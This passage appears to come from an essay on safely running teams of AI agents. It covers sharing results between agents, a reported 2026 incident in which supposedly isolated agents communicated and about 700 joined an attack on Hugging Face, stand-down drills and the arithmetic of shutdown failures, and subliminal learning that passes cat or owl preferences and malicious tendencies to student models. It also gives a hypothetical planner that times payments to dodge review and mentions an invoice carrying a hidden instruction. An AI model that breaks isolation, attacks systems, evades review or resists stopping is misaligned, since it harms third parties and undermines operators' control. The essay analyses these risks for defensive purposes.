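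That higher average comes from sharing results, which team members posted in a forum. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates submitted its new best solution as their own within ten minutes. Isolating the agents would remove this benefit, so developers have a reason to connect them. But too much connection hurt performance. One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, probably because large groups settle on one approach too early. Competition may therefore favour small groups that work apart from one another. However, a boundary only has to reduce copying to improve performance, so it needn't withstand agents that try to cross it.

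Adding a manager made the teams worse on all three tasks in that comparison because the workers had to wait for it, whereas a lead agent helped greatly in financial analysis. A single agent is not always better for a long sequence of steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a million-step task that researchers completed without an error by giving each step to a separate model call. An agent that made one mistake per million steps would finish such a task correctly only 37% of the time. Handoffs probably do little harm there because a short message can contain everything the next step needs, which also makes each step easy to check or repeat.

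### Isolation that people assumed

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The incident shows that running agents separately doesn't make them independent. Any safety argument that relies on independence, such as one based on a vote among several models or a monitor that watches other agents, needs evidence that the agents can't communicate. Testing agents one at a time can't provide that evidence.

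OpenAI described the agents in the incident as research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers don't measure how often agents in ordinary products would do the same. One failure of isolation also doesn't prove that stronger isolation is impossible.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders a whole team of agents to stop, then checks that none of them still has access to any system or is still doing anything. Large teams need such drills because small failure rates add up. If each of 1,200 agents stops with a probability of 99.9%, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them stop is only

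0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

On average, one or two agents would keep running. An agent could pass a thousand separate stop tests in a row and still have a failure rate that high.

### Replacements that inherit a fault

After stopping a faulty part, operators may replace it with one that has the same fault. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produces. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, even though the numbers never mention them.

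In one of the 2025 experiments, a small version of GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and students of normal teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

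The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely related ones. A small example shows why this might matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its number sequences depend on a, and its cat score, which measures how strongly its answers favor cats, is a + b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights to 1, so its cat score becomes 2. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match the teacher's numbers. This raises its a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so its cat score rises to 1. In a model with a different base, the weights that control number sequences may not affect the cat score.

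A company could run into this problem when it replaces the office assistant's planner. Suppose the old planner tends to send payments just before the manager's daily review. The company trains a fresh copy of the same base model on the old planner's records, after deleting every payment sent at a suspicious time. The remaining records look harmless, but they might still pass on the habit. Starting from a different base model, or using training examples from another source, would reduce the risk. The company should also test the new planner specifically for this habit.

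It is unclear how serious the risk is. Researchers have also found the effect in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a habit of avoiding review. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation. If that is right, retraining all of a replacement's weights may be safer. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models. Many companies customise models with low-rank adaptation, so the effect would matter to them even if it is limited to that method.

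### Depending on a part

Even a part that people can stop cleanly becomes harder to stop as they come to depend on it. Branwen's example is drivers who follow satellite directions and lose the ability to notice a bad route. People who no longer do a job themselves are also worse at checking the system that does it, so they may both miss the warning signs and have no other way to get the job done.

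A substitute lowers the cost of stopping only if it works when people need it. Let D be the company's loss from a stop with no substitute, s the share of that loss that a working substitute would prevent, and r the probability that it works. The expected cost of a stop is

C = D(1 − rs).

The table uses invented figures for the office assistant and applies the earlier threshold of C/H, with the harm H at $20 million.

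| Situation | D | s | r | Expected cost C | Stop when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant, staff still do some of the work | $200,000 | 0.9 | 0.95 | $29,000 | 0.15% |
| Two years later, staff out of practice | $1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $790,000 | 4.0% |
| Second system added but never tested | $1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $600,000 | 3.0% |
| Second system tested every month | $1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.95 | $240,000 | 1.2% |

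After two years of growing dependence, the probability of harm at which the manager stops the assistant is about 27 times as high as at the start. Buying a second system helps only a little until the company tests it. Tests raise r by exposing problems that the company can fix, such as an expired password or a file format the substitute can't read. They also give the manager a reason to trust the substitute, and a manager who doubts it will hesitate to stop the assistant.

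The most convincing test is to use the substitute for real work. If the company sends the substitute 5% of its 200 daily requests, and the substitute fails 30% of the time when the main assistant fails 20%, the test causes about one extra failed request a day. A competitor that skips the test avoids those extra failures and will look slightly better until it has to stop its own assistant.

A substitute can pass every such test and still share the main system's fault, especially if both use the same base model. Switching to it would keep the office working but leave the danger in place. The company also needs to test the substitute on the cases that would lead the company to stop the main assistant, such as the invoice with a hidden instruction. For the most dangerous functions, a limited substitute may be better than a capable one. For example, staff who can pay only the 20 most urgent invoices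 by hand each day would keep essential suppliers paid without relying on another language model.
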